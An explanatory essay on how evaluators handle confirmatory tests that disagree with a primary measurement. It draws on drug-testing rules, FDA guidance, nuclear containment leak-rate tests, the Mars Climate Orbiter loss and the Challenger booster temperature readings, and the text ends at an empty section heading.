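# When a Confirmatory Test That Disagrees with a Primary Measurement May Be Accepted in Safety Evaluation

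## What a confirmatory test is and what it means to accept one

A confirmatory test is a second test that checks a first measurement, called the primary measurement, before someone bases a safety decision on it. Pharmaceutical companies, vehicle makers, drug-testing laboratories and nuclear reactor operators work under rules that provide for such tests. Evaluators of AI systems do something similar when a second team repeats a safety evaluation. The decision goes ahead if the second test confirms the first, but becomes difficult if it doesn't.

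Drug testing of transport workers in the United States is a typical case. Suppose one laboratory reports a drug in a driver's urine, but a second laboratory tests the other half of the same sample and cannot find it. A US Department of Transportation rule (2013) then requires the second laboratory to run validity tests on its half to try to find out why. If those tests find an adulterant, a substance added to spoil the test, the first laboratory's half is tested for the same adulterant. If that half also contains it, the medical review officer, the physician who reviews the results, must report that the driver refused to be tested. If it does not, the Department requires the officer to cancel the test.

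No one in that sequence may simply choose the result they find more believable. When, if ever, may an evaluator accept a confirmatory test that disagrees with the primary measurement, and what exactly would the evaluator be accepting?

### Three meanings of acceptance

People use "accept" for three different acts. An evaluator can accept the confirmatory test as valid, meaning that a competent person ran it properly, on the right item, with working equipment. The evaluator can also accept its result in place of the primary measurement, so that only the confirmatory result goes on the record. Or the evaluator can accept the tested item as safe.

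None of these acts commits the evaluator to the next. In the driver's case, the officer may have no complaint about the second laboratory's work but still cancels the test instead of reporting a negative, so the second finding does not replace the first. The US emission rules for motorcycles separate the other two senses. A manufacturer may ask for a retest after the regulator's confirmatory test, and the retest then determines compliance, according to *Testing by the Administrator*, CustomsMobile's reprint of the federal regulation. The regulator therefore accepts the new value, but denies certification if that value exceeds the standard.

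A valid confirmatory test is not by itself a reason to discard the primary measurement, which may be just as valid. Two good measurements of the same thing will always differ by some amount. Assuming that a sound second test should replace the first probably does the most damage, because it seems so reasonable.

### Four kinds of confirmatory test

What a disagreement can reveal depends on what the second test shares with the first.

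In a known-input check, the laboratory measures something whose value it already knows. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on failing test results, gives an example from chromatography, a technique that separates a mixture and measures its components. The analyst injects a reference solution at intervals during a run to watch for drift and noise. If the responses show a malfunction, the laboratory should use none of the data from the suspect period, and it should look for the cause before deciding whether to use any earlier data. The supplemental test that accompanies the leakage test of a reactor containment in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) is also a known-input check. A reading that disagrees with the known value is evidence about the instrument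 and doesn't show whether the product is good. The check also covers only the steps it exercises, so a perfect reading of a reference solution would not reveal that an analyst had failed to dissolve all of the drug out of a tablet.

A split-sample test gives part of the same sample to another laboratory with its own staff and equipment, so it can expose an error that the first laboratory makes every time. If the two disagree, either one laboratory has erred or the two portions were not alike, which is why the transport rule then has the second laboratory look for adulterants. The first laboratory reports a positive only above a cutoff concentration, but the second must ignore the cutoff and check only whether the drug is present. Otherwise, ordinary scatter could put a driver's sample slightly above the cutoff in one laboratory and slightly below it in the other, and the results would disagree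 even if neither laboratory had erred and the portions were alike. The more recent wording in National Compliance's *What does the second laboratory do with the split specimen* keeps the instruction to ignore the cutoff.

A retest by the same laboratory after a failure is a much weaker check on method because the same people use the same procedure, so any constant bias in it will appear in both results. The retest can expose an accident, such as a bad dilution, a damaged tablet, or an instrument that malfunctioned for an hour. The FDA allows a laboratory to inject the same solution again when it suspects a temporary equipment fault. It warns that such hypotheses are hard to prove, though the repeat can provide strong evidence that the instrument caused the failure. The failure may also be real. Under the agency's guidance, every failing result should be traced to either the measurement or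 the manufacturing process. Regulators restrict retests partly because, in a batch of uneven quality, one tablet could fail and another pass, with both results accurate.

Finally, a regulator may test a manufacturer's product itself. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may measure emissions from any of the engines on which a heavy-duty engine maker bases its emission data. The test is then run in a different laboratory, by a tester that isn't selling the engine. A disagreement can come from the laboratories, from the way the manufacturer prepared or ran its own test, or from the engine itself. In one confirmatory procedure that the EPA describes, a manufacturer whose engine fails on the first day may make mechanical repairs on the second, provided that it documents them. If the engine then passes, both results may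 be correct, because the repairs changed the engine between tests.

The regulator's test also carries authority that the others lack. For one class of emission tests, the eCFR makes the agency's results the official data whenever the agency and the manufacturer have both tested the same engine. This rule, however, is not evidence that the agency's results are more accurate.

### The terms of measurement

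Before asking whether two results disagree, we have to check that they are measurements of the same thing. In its vocabulary for all measuring sciences, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". That quantity includes the conditions under which it is specified. In JCGM's example, a steel rod's length is specified at 20 °C, so someone who measures it flawlessly at 23 °C still has to correct for the temperature. Measuring can also change the item, as when a voltmeter draws enough current to lower the voltage of the battery under test. And since no definition lists every condition, some doubt always remains about what the measurand is. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty, and even a better instrument cannot reduce the total uncertainty below it.

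Standard uncertainty is the doubt about a measured value, expressed as a standard deviation. If a laboratory reports 9.8 units with a standard uncertainty of 0.5, and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, there is about a 95% probability that the true value lies between 8.8 and 10.8.

Repeatability is the spread of results when the same operators repeat the same procedure with the same equipment, in the same place, over a short time. Reproducibility is the spread when the place, operators and equipment change. Evaluators should judge a same-laboratory retest against repeatability, and a split-sample test or a regulator's test against reproducibility. Reproducibility is normally the wider spread, so a gap that would be alarming within one laboratory may be unremarkable between two.

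Two thresholds are easy to confuse. The agreement band is the largest difference between two results that still counts as agreement, and any larger difference is a discrepancy. The acceptance limit is the value the item must meet for the evaluator to judge it safe. A US fuel-economy rule, which CustomsMobile reprints, sets an agreement band by requiring a manufacturer to test again if its original and confirmatory tests differ by 3% or more, however economical the car is.

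An example shows that the two thresholds are independent. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to pass-or-fail decisions from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), mentions waste water that may contain at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. Suppose that 10 is the acceptance limit and that two laboratories have settled on an agreement band of 1.5.

- Results of 12.0 and 12.6 differ by 0.6. They agree, and both fail the limit.
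- Results of 5.0 and 8.0 differ by 3.0. They disagree, and both pass.
- Results of 9.8 and 10.3 differ by 0.5. They agree, yet one passes and the other fails.

The last pair is the awkward one because its readings fall on opposite sides of the limit, yet there is no discrepancy to investigate. According to the OIML guide, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% when a measured value is right at the limit. Evaluators can reduce the chance of passing a bad item by setting the acceptance limit inside the legal one, leaving a gap that the guide calls a guard band. With a standard uncertainty of 0.5, a guard band two standard uncertainties wide would move the acceptance limit for mercury from 10 to 9 and keep the probability that an accepted sample is really over 10 to at most 2.3%.

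A guard band can also reduce the risk of wrongly flagging a sample. For nandrolone, a steroid that occurs naturally in some farm animals, the guide sets out a screening test with a legal threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory adds known amounts of the steroid to ten blank samples, finds a standard deviation of 0.20, and treats a sample as suspect only from 2.37 upwards, so that it has clear evidence before it acts. The straddling problem then moves to 2.37, where readings of 2.30 and 2.45 would still fall on opposite sides while differing by less than one standard deviation.

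### Pass and fail in either order

Two tests, each with two possible verdicts, can produce four combinations. In each combination, the error to guard against is either a false acceptance, in which an unsafe item passes, or a false rejection, in which a safe item fails.

| First result | Second result | Example (mercury, limit 10) | Within the band of 1.5? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 5.0, then 8.0 | No | False acceptance, if an error common to both tests hides a real excess |
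| Fail | Fail | 12.0, then 12.6 | Yes | False rejection, if both tests read too high |
| Pass | Fail | 9.8, then 10.3 | Yes | False acceptance, if the evaluator keeps the first result |
| Fail | Pass | 11.5, then 7.5 | No | False acceptance, if the evaluator takes the second result |

The top row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Both results pass, but 5.0 and 8.0 cannot both be good measurements of the same water, and whatever went wrong may affect the next sample, which could be nearer the limit.

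In the mixed rows, a pass and a fail on a single item carry the same information in either order if the two tests are equally good and their errors are independent. But the order affects what happens when evaluators follow a policy over many items.

Suppose that each test gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. A laboratory that retests every failure, and lets the later result stand, will pass an unsafe item if it passes at once (10%) or fails and then passes (90% × 10% = 9%). The chance of false acceptance has nearly doubled, to 19%. A laboratory that instead tests every pass again, and lets the later result stand, accepts an unsafe item only if it passes twice, which happens 1% of the time. The price falls on safe items: the second laboratory wrongly rejects 19% of them and the first only 1%. Neither laboratory has cheated or made a mistake in any single test. The entire difference comes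 from which verdicts they chose to question. (If the errors are not independent, as with a biased method, a second test changes less in both directions.)

The public is therefore at risk if the evaluator ignores a confirmatory fail that follows a pass, or accepts a confirmatory pass that follows a fail. The party that wants the item released has much more reason to request a second test after a fail than after a pass, which pushes practice towards the 19% policy unless a rule prevents it.

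The OIML guide notes that the risk of a wrong decision depends on the production process as well as the measurement. A company that almost never makes a bad batch can therefore fairly argue that a lone failure is more likely to be a laboratory error than a bad product. This may well be correct, but the FDA does not let a company act on it. The agency holds that laboratory error should be relatively rare, and that a company should not blame a failing result on the analysis until an investigation has clearly established a root cause in the laboratory. A good track record would make laboratory error a plausible explanation for every failing batch, including those that were bad.

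Disagreement alone rarely entitles anyone to pick a result. It shows that something differed between the tests, perhaps the instrument, the laboratory, the sample, the item tested or the quantity measured, but not which number is wrong. Under the fuel-economy rule that CustomsMobile reprints, however, a manufacturer faced with a difference of 3% or more may skip the retest and choose a result, but only the lower of the two.

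## The leakage test of a nuclear reactor containment, worked through as a complete rule

A nuclear reactor's containment is the nearly airtight structure around it that holds in radioactive material after an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets operators choose between two sets of requirements for testing the containment for leaks. Option B is a performance-based programme. Option A, in the 2011 edition of the rule, prescribes each step, including what the operator must do if the confirmatory test disagrees with the primary measurement.

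Under Option A, a Type A test measures the leakage of the whole containment. The measured rate must be below 0.75 La, where La is the maximum allowable leakage rate, given as the percentage of the contained air that may escape in a day. A supplemental test must then verify the accuracy of the Type A test, and the two results may differ by at most 0.25 La. If they differ by more, the operator must determine the reason, take corrective action and perform a successful supplemental test.

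### Measuring the leak

Air escapes from a containment through many small paths at once, such as welds, valve seats and seals, so nobody can put a meter on the leak itself. The operator instead pumps air into the containment, closes it and calculates how much air remains as the hours pass. Cafarell and Wollman (1980), in *Report on Primary Containment Integrated Leak Rate Test*, describe such a test at Pilgrim, a plant of the Boston Edison Company. Sensors record pressure, temperature and humidity, and the ideal gas law turns the readings into a weight of dry air:

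W = 144 V (P − Pv) / (R T)

Here V is the free volume in cubic feet, P the total pressure and Pv the pressure of the water vapour (both in pounds per square inch), T the absolute temperature and R the gas constant for air. The factor of 144 converts the pressures to pounds per square foot. The engineers fit a straight line to the weights over 24 hours, and the slope of the line divided by the starting weight gives the leak rate in percent per day.

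Pilgrim's containment held about 52,000 pounds of air and lost roughly 5.4 pounds an hour. If the average temperature reading drifted by 0.05°F in an hour while the real temperature stayed the same, the error would be as large as that hour's leak, which is a good reason to want a second test.

### Adding a known leak

Running the Type A test again with the same sensors would repeat most of their errors. In the superimposed-leak method, the engineers instead open a small valve and let air out through a flowmeter at a known rate, Lo. The containment now loses air through its own leaks and through the valve, and the same sensors measure the combined loss, Lc. If Lam is the leak that the Type A test found, Lc should equal Lo + Lam. The supplemental test succeeds if

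|Lc − (Lo + Lam)| ≤ 0.25 La

If the operator tests at reduced pressure, Lt and Ltm take the place of La and Lam.

The method is a known-input check, but the known leak is added to an unknown one. It is like putting a one-kilogram weight on a scale that already holds a parcel. If the reading rises by one kilogram, the scale responds correctly to added weight, but it may not have read zero when empty.

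Algebra shows the same thing. Suppose the true leak is L, the sensors register a fraction g of any real loss, and a steady disturbance adds a false leak d. The Type A test then gives gL + d, and the supplemental test gives g(L + Lo) + d. Subtracting Lo and the Type A result from the supplemental result leaves (g − 1)Lo, which does not depend on d.

Steady disturbances of this kind are a practical concern. According to Pilgrim's test procedure, a rising water level inside the containment will mask a leak because the water compresses the remaining air. If the water rose at the same rate through both tests, they would agree while both understated the leak. The engineers therefore had to measure the water separately, and they added 0.020% a day to the result to correct for it. They also fitted a pressure gauge during the test to check for air leaking into the containment from a supply line.

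### The Pilgrim test of 1980

Pilgrim ran its test at 23 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, about half the peak accident pressure of 45. Its La was 1.0% a day. The engineers calculated Lt, the allowance at the lower pressure, by multiplying La by the square root of the ratio of the two absolute pressures, which gave 0.7946% a day. The agreement band was therefore 0.1986% a day and the acceptance limit 0.596% a day.

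The Type A test measured a leakage rate of 0.247% a day. The engineers then let air out at 14.88 standard cubic feet per minute, which they converted to 3.081% a day, and measured the combined loss over four hours.

- Expected combined loss: 3.081 + 0.247 = 3.328
- Measured combined loss: 3.147
- Deviation: 0.181, against a band of 0.1986

The containment should have lost about 72.3 pounds of air an hour and appeared to lose 68.3. The difference of 3.9 pounds an hour was within the permitted 4.3, so the supplemental test succeeded, and Cafarell and Wollman declared the Type A test validated.

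The test passed by only 0.018% a day. The deviation used up 91% of the band and equalled 73% of the leak that the test was supposed to verify. The fit to the four hours of data had a 95% confidence allowance of about 0.055% a day, three times the passing margin. The criterion does not include this allowance, unlike the statistical agreement tests used in some other fields.

The conversion of the imposed flow is more troubling, because the deviation would have exceeded the band if Lo had been only 0.6% larger. A standard cubic foot is the amount of air that fills a cubic foot at a stated temperature and pressure, so its weight depends on the temperature chosen. Pilgrim used three conversions, which give different results for the same flow. The reported 3.081% implies about 0.0749 pounds per cubic foot, which is right for air at about 70 °F. Pilgrim's procedure uses 0.076 pounds to convert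 the acceptance limit to a weight, which is right for about 60 °F. To convert the leakage of individual valves, the engineers compared volumes without correcting for temperature.

| Conversion of 14.88 cubic feet per minute | Lo (% a day) | Deviation | Share of band | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3.081 | 0.181 | 91% | Pass |
| By volume, as for the leaking valves | 3.094 | 0.194 | 98% | Pass |
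| By weight, at the procedure's 0.076 pounds | 3.125 | 0.225 | 113% | Fail |

The calibration record of the flowmeters should say which temperature applies. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether Pilgrim passed.

The containment's volume cancels out of the Type A result, because both the air lost and the air present are proportional to it, but it doesn't cancel when the engineers express the imposed flow as a percentage of the contained air. If the true volume had been 0.6% smaller than the 270,000 cubic feet assumed, the supplemental test would have failed even though the Type A result was unaffected.

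### The size of the imposed leak

Pilgrim's imposed leak was nearly four times Lt. The plant's procedure specifies a leak of 75% to 125% of Lt. Its references include a 1979 draft that, judging by the shared title, became the industry standard ANSI/ANS-56.8. But the procedure divides the volume of air that may leak in a full day by four hours instead of 24, which gives a range of 17.19 to 28.66 cubic feet per minute. Dividing by 24 hours gives 2.87 to 4.78. The actual leak of 14.88 cubic feet per minute was below the procedure's range and about three times the top of the correct range.

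Two later tests used a leak close to La. Commonwealth Edison's *Reactor Containment Building Integrated Leak Rate Test* (1992) describes one, on the second unit at LaSalle in Illinois, and Quad-Cities Nuclear Power Station's report of the same title (1992) describes the other. Both plants used a shorter method, with a Type A measurement of about seven hours and a supplemental test of about four.

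| Percent per day | Pilgrim 1980 | LaSalle 1992 | Quad Cities 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A leak | 0.247 | 0.2534 | 0.1764 |
| Imposed leak | 3.081 | 0.6633 | 1.0339 |
| Expected combined loss | 3.328 | 0.9167 | 1.2103 |
| Measured combined loss | 3.147 | 0.8285 | 1.0593 |
| Deviation | 0.181 | 0.0882 | 0.151 |
| Agreement band | 0.1986 | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| Deviation as share of band | 91% | 55% | 60% |
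| Deviation as share of imposed leak | 5.9% | 13.3% | 14.6% |

Pilgrim's deviation took up the largest share of its band, even though its sensors registered the imposed leak the most accurately by a wide margin. As the algebra above shows, the deviation is (g − 1)Lo, so a given sensor error produces a larger deviation when the imposed leak is larger, while the band stays the same. The test allows a response error of 25% when the imposed leak equals La, but only about 6% with the leak imposed at Pilgrim. With an imposed leak equal to Lt and the same 5.9% error, Pilgrim's deviation would have been 0.047, less than a quarter of its band.

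An operator can therefore make the supplemental test easier or harder to pass by changing the size of the imposed leak, without changing the agreement band. Guidance on the size of the leak has to accompany the rule, because a very small leak would almost guarantee a pass and the 0.25 La band would then mean very little.

The smaller leaks also made the later tests less sensitive to the conversion. Only an error of about 11% at LaSalle, or about 10% at Quad Cities, would have reversed the result. Both reports contain a similar inconsistency. LaSalle's La appears as both 385.7 standard cubic feet per hour and 0.635% a day, and at that ratio the imposed flow of 397.4 would be about 0.654% instead of 0.6633%. The equivalent mismatch at Quad Cities is about 0.75%. There may be good reasons for these differences, such as a nominal temperature in one place and a measured one in the other, and both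 are far too small to reverse either result.

The combined loss was below the expected value in all three tests. If the errors were random, all three results would fall on the same side one time in four, so this is weak evidence of a common bias. Because all three tests passed, the rule did not require anyone to look for a bias.

### Why the band is a quarter of the safety limit

The agreement band does not reflect the accuracy of the instruments. Before the LaSalle test, engineers calculated a total instrument uncertainty of 0.0112% a day, and the band was fourteen times as wide. The deviation of 0.0882% a day was almost eight times the instrument uncertainty, so something other than the known instrument errors probably contributed to it. Under a band based on those errors, LaSalle would have had a discrepancy to investigate. Quad-Cities Nuclear Power Station did no instrument error analysis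 for its test.

The band is probably wide because the regulator wants to know whether the measurement is wrong by enough to endanger anyone. The acceptance limit is 0.75 La and the band is 0.25 La, so if a containment just meets the limit and its Type A result is too low by the full width of the band, it still leaks no more than La. The rule doesn't give this explanation, but the numbers fit it well.

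At Pilgrim, for example, the total leakage with all corrections was 0.4035% a day. If the Type A test had understated the leak by the entire deviation of 0.181, the total would have been about 0.584, still just under the limit of 0.596. The disagreement was therefore too small to change the decision, even though it was large compared with the leak.

This reasoning has two weaknesses. A steady false leak doesn't show up in the deviation, so the true error can be larger than the band. The margin between 0.75 La and La may also have to cover any deterioration before the next Type A test, and Option A schedules only three such tests in ten years. That margin cannot fully cover both measurement error and deterioration.

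The band also limits later uses of the result. At Quad Cities, subtracting the imposed leak from the combined loss in the supplemental test gives 0.025% a day for the containment's own leak, a seventh of the 0.1764% from the Type A test. That is good enough to show that the leak is far below 0.75%, but not to track small changes over time. The Quad Cities engineers compared the result with nine earlier tests, which ranged from 0.11% to 0.46%, and concluded that the containment had not substantially deteriorated. A band of 0.25% covers most of that range, so although the conclusion may well be right, the supplemental test adds little support for it.

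Engineers can also influence the result before any comparison by choosing which sensors to include. Commonwealth Edison recommends removing a failed sensor from all the data, including readings from before the apparent failure, so that the calculated values do not jump. At LaSalle, the engineers excluded a humidity sensor that had lost its shield and was giving erratic readings. They did so before the measurement began, which is the best time. The company also correctly warns that leaving bad readings in can jeopardize a short test, but this risk gives the tester a motive to find fault with inconvenient sensors.

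### As found and as left

Two leakage rates matter for a containment, the as-found rate before repairs and the as-left rate after them. The as-left rate shows whether the reactor can safely restart. The as-found rate shows how well the containment would have worked during the months before the test, and nobody can measure it once a mechanic has tightened the bolts.

Option A forbids repairs and adjustments between the start of the containment inspection and the Type A test, so that the test measures the as-found leakage rate. If engineers discover a leak that would interfere with the test or make it fail, they must stop the test, measure that leak separately, repair it and repeat the Type A test. They must also report the repair and the change in leakage.

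Engineers at Pilgrim got this wrong. Pressurization began at 05:00 on 5 May 1980, and within hours they found water leaking from a pipe flange on a turbine exhaust line at an estimated 20 to 30 gallons a minute. They spent much of the morning tightening the bolts, which didn't stop the leak, and then let the pressure down. They measured the flange only after that, when the bolts were tighter than they had been at the start of the test. It leaked 6.63 litres of air a minute, and they then replaced the gasket.

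Government inspectors cited the plant for making a repair without measuring the as-found leakage. The same citation covered a valve that engineers closed on the second attempt. The valve had been open even though its control switch was in the closed position, because someone had piped its air supply incorrectly. The inspectors issued another citation because workers had taken the flange apart on 2 May and put it back together without testing it. According to the inspectors, the flange's leakage contributed to the failure of the Type A test on 5 May.

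The 0.247% therefore comes from a second attempt, made after the engineers had changed the containment. During that attempt they found more leaks, closed valves to isolate the leaking paths, and continued the test. They then measured those paths separately and added 0.0815% a day to the total. Without this addition, the containment would have looked tighter than it was.

At LaSalle the as-left rate passed and the as-found rate failed. The as-left rate was 0.3523% a day, below the acceptance limit of 0.476%. To estimate the as-found rate, the engineers added back the 0.2632% by which repairs during the shutdown had reduced leakage. Most of that reduction came from replacing one pair of valves on a water-cleaning system. The total, 0.6155%, exceeded the acceptance limit but was below the La of 0.635%.

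Commonwealth Edison could accept both figures. The as-left rate passed, but the as-found rate had failed for the second time in a row. After two consecutive failures, Option A requires more frequent testing until two consecutive tests pass. The company scheduled the next test for the following refuelling shutdown.

Quad Cities had an exemption that allowed it to test at the end of the shutdown, after repairs and adjustments. An operator with such an exemption has to reconstruct the as-found leakage rate from tests of individual valves and seals, as LaSalle did. The reconstruction can include only the leaks that those tests measured before the repairs.

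### When the supplemental test fails

Quad Cities also had to run its test twice in 1992, for a reason unrelated to the supplemental test. Less than an hour into the first measurement, a fire-suppression system accidentally drenched a transformer and cut power to the test equipment. The operators abandoned the test, let the pressure down and started again three days after the first attempt had begun. This was a clearly legitimate reason to restart, because it was documented, it was independent of the readings, and there was not yet a result that anyone might have wanted to discard.

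A failed supplemental test would be harder to handle. Suppose the Pilgrim engineers had used 0.076 pounds per cubic foot and found a deviation of 0.225. They would have had to determine the reason, and they might soon have noticed that the test would pass with 0.0749. That correction would be legitimate if the flowmeters' calibration called for it, but the engineers had no similar incentive to check the conversion after passing. Choosing and recording the conversion before the test would remove the temptation to pick one that gives a pass.

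The rule also calls for a new supplemental test after the repair but does not expressly call for a new Type A test. A containment with an La of 1.0 and a true leak of 0.8 should fail the limit of 0.75. If the sensors register only 70% of any loss, the Type A test gives 0.56 and the containment passes. The supplemental test, with an imposed leak of 1.0, gives 1.26 against an expected 1.56, and the deviation of 0.30 correctly reveals a problem. After the engineers find the fault and fix the sensors, the new supplemental test gives 1.80, which differs from 1.56 by 0.24 and is within the band. If the operator keeps the old Type A result, a containment that should have failed will pass, with a successful supplemental test to confirm the result.

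An operator could close the gap by treating a new or recalculated Type A result as part of the corrective action whenever the fault also affected the first measurement. This is the sensible reading of "corrective action", and it should be made explicit in a rule for any other field.

Option A has no provision for an operator who cannot explain why the two results disagree. It doesn't allow the operator to average them, keep the more conservative one or repeat the supplemental test until it passes. On a literal reading, the accuracy of the Type A test then remains unverified, no matter how little leakage the test measured.

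## Checking that both tests measured the same thing in the same units

When two tests disagree, the evaluator should first check that both measured the same quantity, defined the same way. The Pilgrim engineers' supplemental test passed or failed depending on which temperature was used to define a cubic foot of air, and more leakage data would not have settled which temperature to use.

This check has to come before any statistical comparison. A laboratory's standard uncertainty covers only the sources of error the laboratory considered, and it doesn't allow for someone recording pounds instead of newtons. Taking more readings doesn't correct that mistake, because averaging only reduces the scatter around the wrong value. Results in different units can also appear to agree by accident. If one test gives 10 pound-force seconds and another gives 10 newton seconds, the numbers are identical,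 but the first quantity is more than four times the second.

### What to compare

The first check is whether both testers examined the same item or sample. Serial numbers and sample labels should show this, although the two halves of a split sample may still differ.

The next step is to compare the units in both the data files and the final reports, because people will assume that a number without a unit is in the unit they expect. The pattern of a disagreement can help identify its cause, since a wrong unit usually multiplies every result by the same factor, while an instrument with a wrong zero adds the same amount to each.

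The reference conditions, such as the temperature and pressure for which each tester states a volume of gas, must match too. (An AI model's harness, the software, prompts and tools through which an evaluator runs it, raises a similar problem.)

A percentage also needs a stated basis. In an example published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, workers preparing for a freezing night in January 1986 added about 1,400 gallons of antifreeze to water troughs below the shuttle's boosters. The troughs' water capacity was 6,580 gallons, and the ice inspection team reported an antifreeze-to-water ratio of 21.3%, which is 1,400 divided by 6,580. If 6,580 gallons was the total after mixing, the true ratio was 27.0%. If it was the water alone, the reported ratio was right, but antifreeze made up only 17.5% of the mixture. The troughs did freeze, and the mixture's freezing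 point depends on which of these is true.

Calibration ties an instrument's readings to a known standard through a chain of comparisons that metrologists call traceability. *Calibration Report* (Fabbri, 2020) describes an infrared thermometer that was out of tolerance because its internal reference had shifted. A calibration can detect such a shift without showing when it happened, which puts every reading since the last good calibration in doubt. If two instruments are calibrated against the same faulty standard, their readings will agree but both will be wrong.

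The time and place of each measurement matter if conditions are changing. Near Challenger's launch pad, the air at ground level was 24°F at 7:00 and 36°F at the launch at 11:38. It was about 5°F colder at the height of the boosters' lower joints. A ground-level reading at launch could therefore be about 17°F higher than a 7:00 reading at joint height, even if both thermometers were accurate.

Finally, the evaluator should ask whether anyone repaired, adjusted or replaced anything between the tests. While preparing Challenger's right booster, workers tightened a stud that would hold it to the launch platform. The stud had to stretch by at least 0.0599 inches, but it stretched 0.0570 on the first attempt and 0.0559 on the second. The workers then noticed hydraulic fluid leaking from the tensioning tool, which could have explained both failures. They fitted another tool, but the same stud stretched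 0.0559 inches again. They got a pass, at 0.0604 inches, only after replacing the stud. That pass is evidence about the new stud, so it does not cast doubt on the old stud's three failures.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, on 11 December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, just after it began the engine burn meant to put it into orbit. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a unit error in a single data file.

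The spacecraft steadied itself with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array kept speeding them up, so the spacecraft occasionally fired its thrusters to let them slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. On the ground, a program called Small Forces calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and wrote it to the Angular Momentum Desaturation file. The specification required newton seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds.

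One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software counted only about 22% of each push. Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the errors built up over nine months.

The navigators had signs of trouble long before the arrival. For the first four months, formatting errors kept them from using the file, so they modelled the firings themselves from e-mails giving the time of each one. They began using corrected files in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that the files understated the effect of the firings.

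The size of the error was much harder to see. The navigators tracked the spacecraft partly by its Doppler shift, the change in radio frequency caused by motion towards or away from the Earth. Most of the thrust was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and the Earth, so only a small part of the error appeared in the tracking data. As the spacecraft approached Mars, the navigators calculated its path from Doppler data alone, from range data alone and from both together. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put it closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody resolved the difference.

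The expected height of the closest approach to Mars also kept falling:

| Stage | Closest approach (km) |
|---|---|
| Aim of the last course correction, on 15 September | 226 |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 |
| Estimate about an hour before the engine burn | As low as 110 |
| Recalculated after the loss, in the right units | 57 |

NASA considered 80 kilometres the lowest survivable height, and every estimate available before the burn was above it, so a check against that limit alone would have passed the spacecraft each time. But the estimate fell by at least 56 kilometres within a week of a correction meant to set the height at 226 kilometres, and then it fell again. Random errors would be unlikely to keep pushing it so far in one direction.

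The investigators found several reasons why nobody pursued this properly. The navigators raised conflicts in the data by e-mail instead of through the project's formal anomaly reports, and some team members didn't understand what those reports were for. The navigation team had joined shortly before launch and had not helped test the ground software. A team lead and one navigator were handling the orbiter while the project ran three missions at once. Shortly before the burn, staff discussed using a contingency plan to raise the orbiter's path, but they had not completed the tests and procedures it needed.

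The spacecraft had also been calculating the velocity changes itself, in the right units, and sending the results to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch. According to NASA, an early comparison of those results with the tracking data might have exposed the error. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the velocity discrepancies, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later.

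It's easy to judge the team unfairly in hindsight, because the cause is now known. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) puts more weight on the failure to verify the software before flight, and treats the anomalies during the flight as a second chance that the team missed. But before the loss, the navigators had only a set of calculations that disagreed, and nothing identified the problem as one of units. An evaluator who waits for evidence of a unit error before checking the units will probably wait too long.

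### The booster temperatures before the Challenger launch

On the morning of 28 January 1986, NASA's ice inspection team pointed an infrared thermometer at Challenger's two solid rocket boosters. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1992) gives the readings as 7 to 9°F on the right booster and 23 to 25°F on the left. The boosters stood in the same cold air, so a gap of about 15°F needed an explanation, even though neither measurement was formally a confirmatory test of the other. Challenger broke up soon after launch because a joint in the right booster leaked hot gas past its rubber seals.

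The Presidential Commission published the engineers' later analysis of these readings. The air at the pad had been about 22°F. A booster can become somewhat colder than the air by losing heat to the night sky and the cold fuel tank, but the engineers did not think that it could reach 9°F. The difference mattered, because early test data put the stiffness of the seal material at 3,170 pounds per square inch at 25°F and 16,400 at 10°F. (Even a perfect reading would have given the temperature of the booster's surface hours before launch. The temperature of the seals at launch is a different measurand, and the engineers had to estimate it with a thermal model.)

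Three NASA centres tested the thermometer or others of the same model. They found a large error when it was carried from a warm room into the cold. The error disappeared once the instrument had adjusted, which NASA says takes at least 40 minutes in such weather. The instrument also calculated temperature as if every surface radiated heat perfectly. This is nearly true of ice but not of the bare booster, so readings of the booster needed a further correction.

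| °F | Right booster | Left booster |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 9 | 23 |
| Correction for the unsettled instrument | +9.5 | +9.5 |
| Correction for the surface | +3.0 | 0 |
| Corrected range | 18 to 25 | 30 to 35 |
| Range predicted by thermal analysis | 20 to 26 | 26 to 30 |

The largest correction is the same for both boosters, so it cannot explain why they differed. Together, the corrections reduce the gap only from 14°F to 11°F. Most of the remaining gap was probably real. Water had sprayed onto the left booster and frozen there, which would have held its surface near 32°F. *Lessons Learned* gives a different impression because it mentions the unsettled instrument only for the right booster.

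The engineers had one rough check on their correction from the launch pad itself, but it is much weaker evidence than the tests of the thermometer. The thermometer's corrected reading for the icy water troughs was 14 to 20°F, and the antifreeze mixture was supposed to freeze at 16°F. However, later tests suggested that the top layer might have frozen at 18 to 22°F, and a reviewer raised the possibility of 8 to 10°F in a note in the Presidential Commission's volumes. The uncorrected reading must have been about 7 or 8°F, so the reviewer's figure would fit it better than the corrected reading.

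Nobody made any of these corrections before the launch, because the ice team did not report the readings to launch officials. Charles Stevenson, a member of the team, told the Presidential Commission that the launch criteria set no temperature limit for that part of the booster. Jesse Moore, the head of the shuttle programme, testified that the low readings would have forced him to "get some answers" before allowing the flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Was Never Told How Cold Booster Got*. The readings were hard to believe and broke no limit, so the team had no reason under the rules to report them.

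### When a corrected conversion can rescue a result

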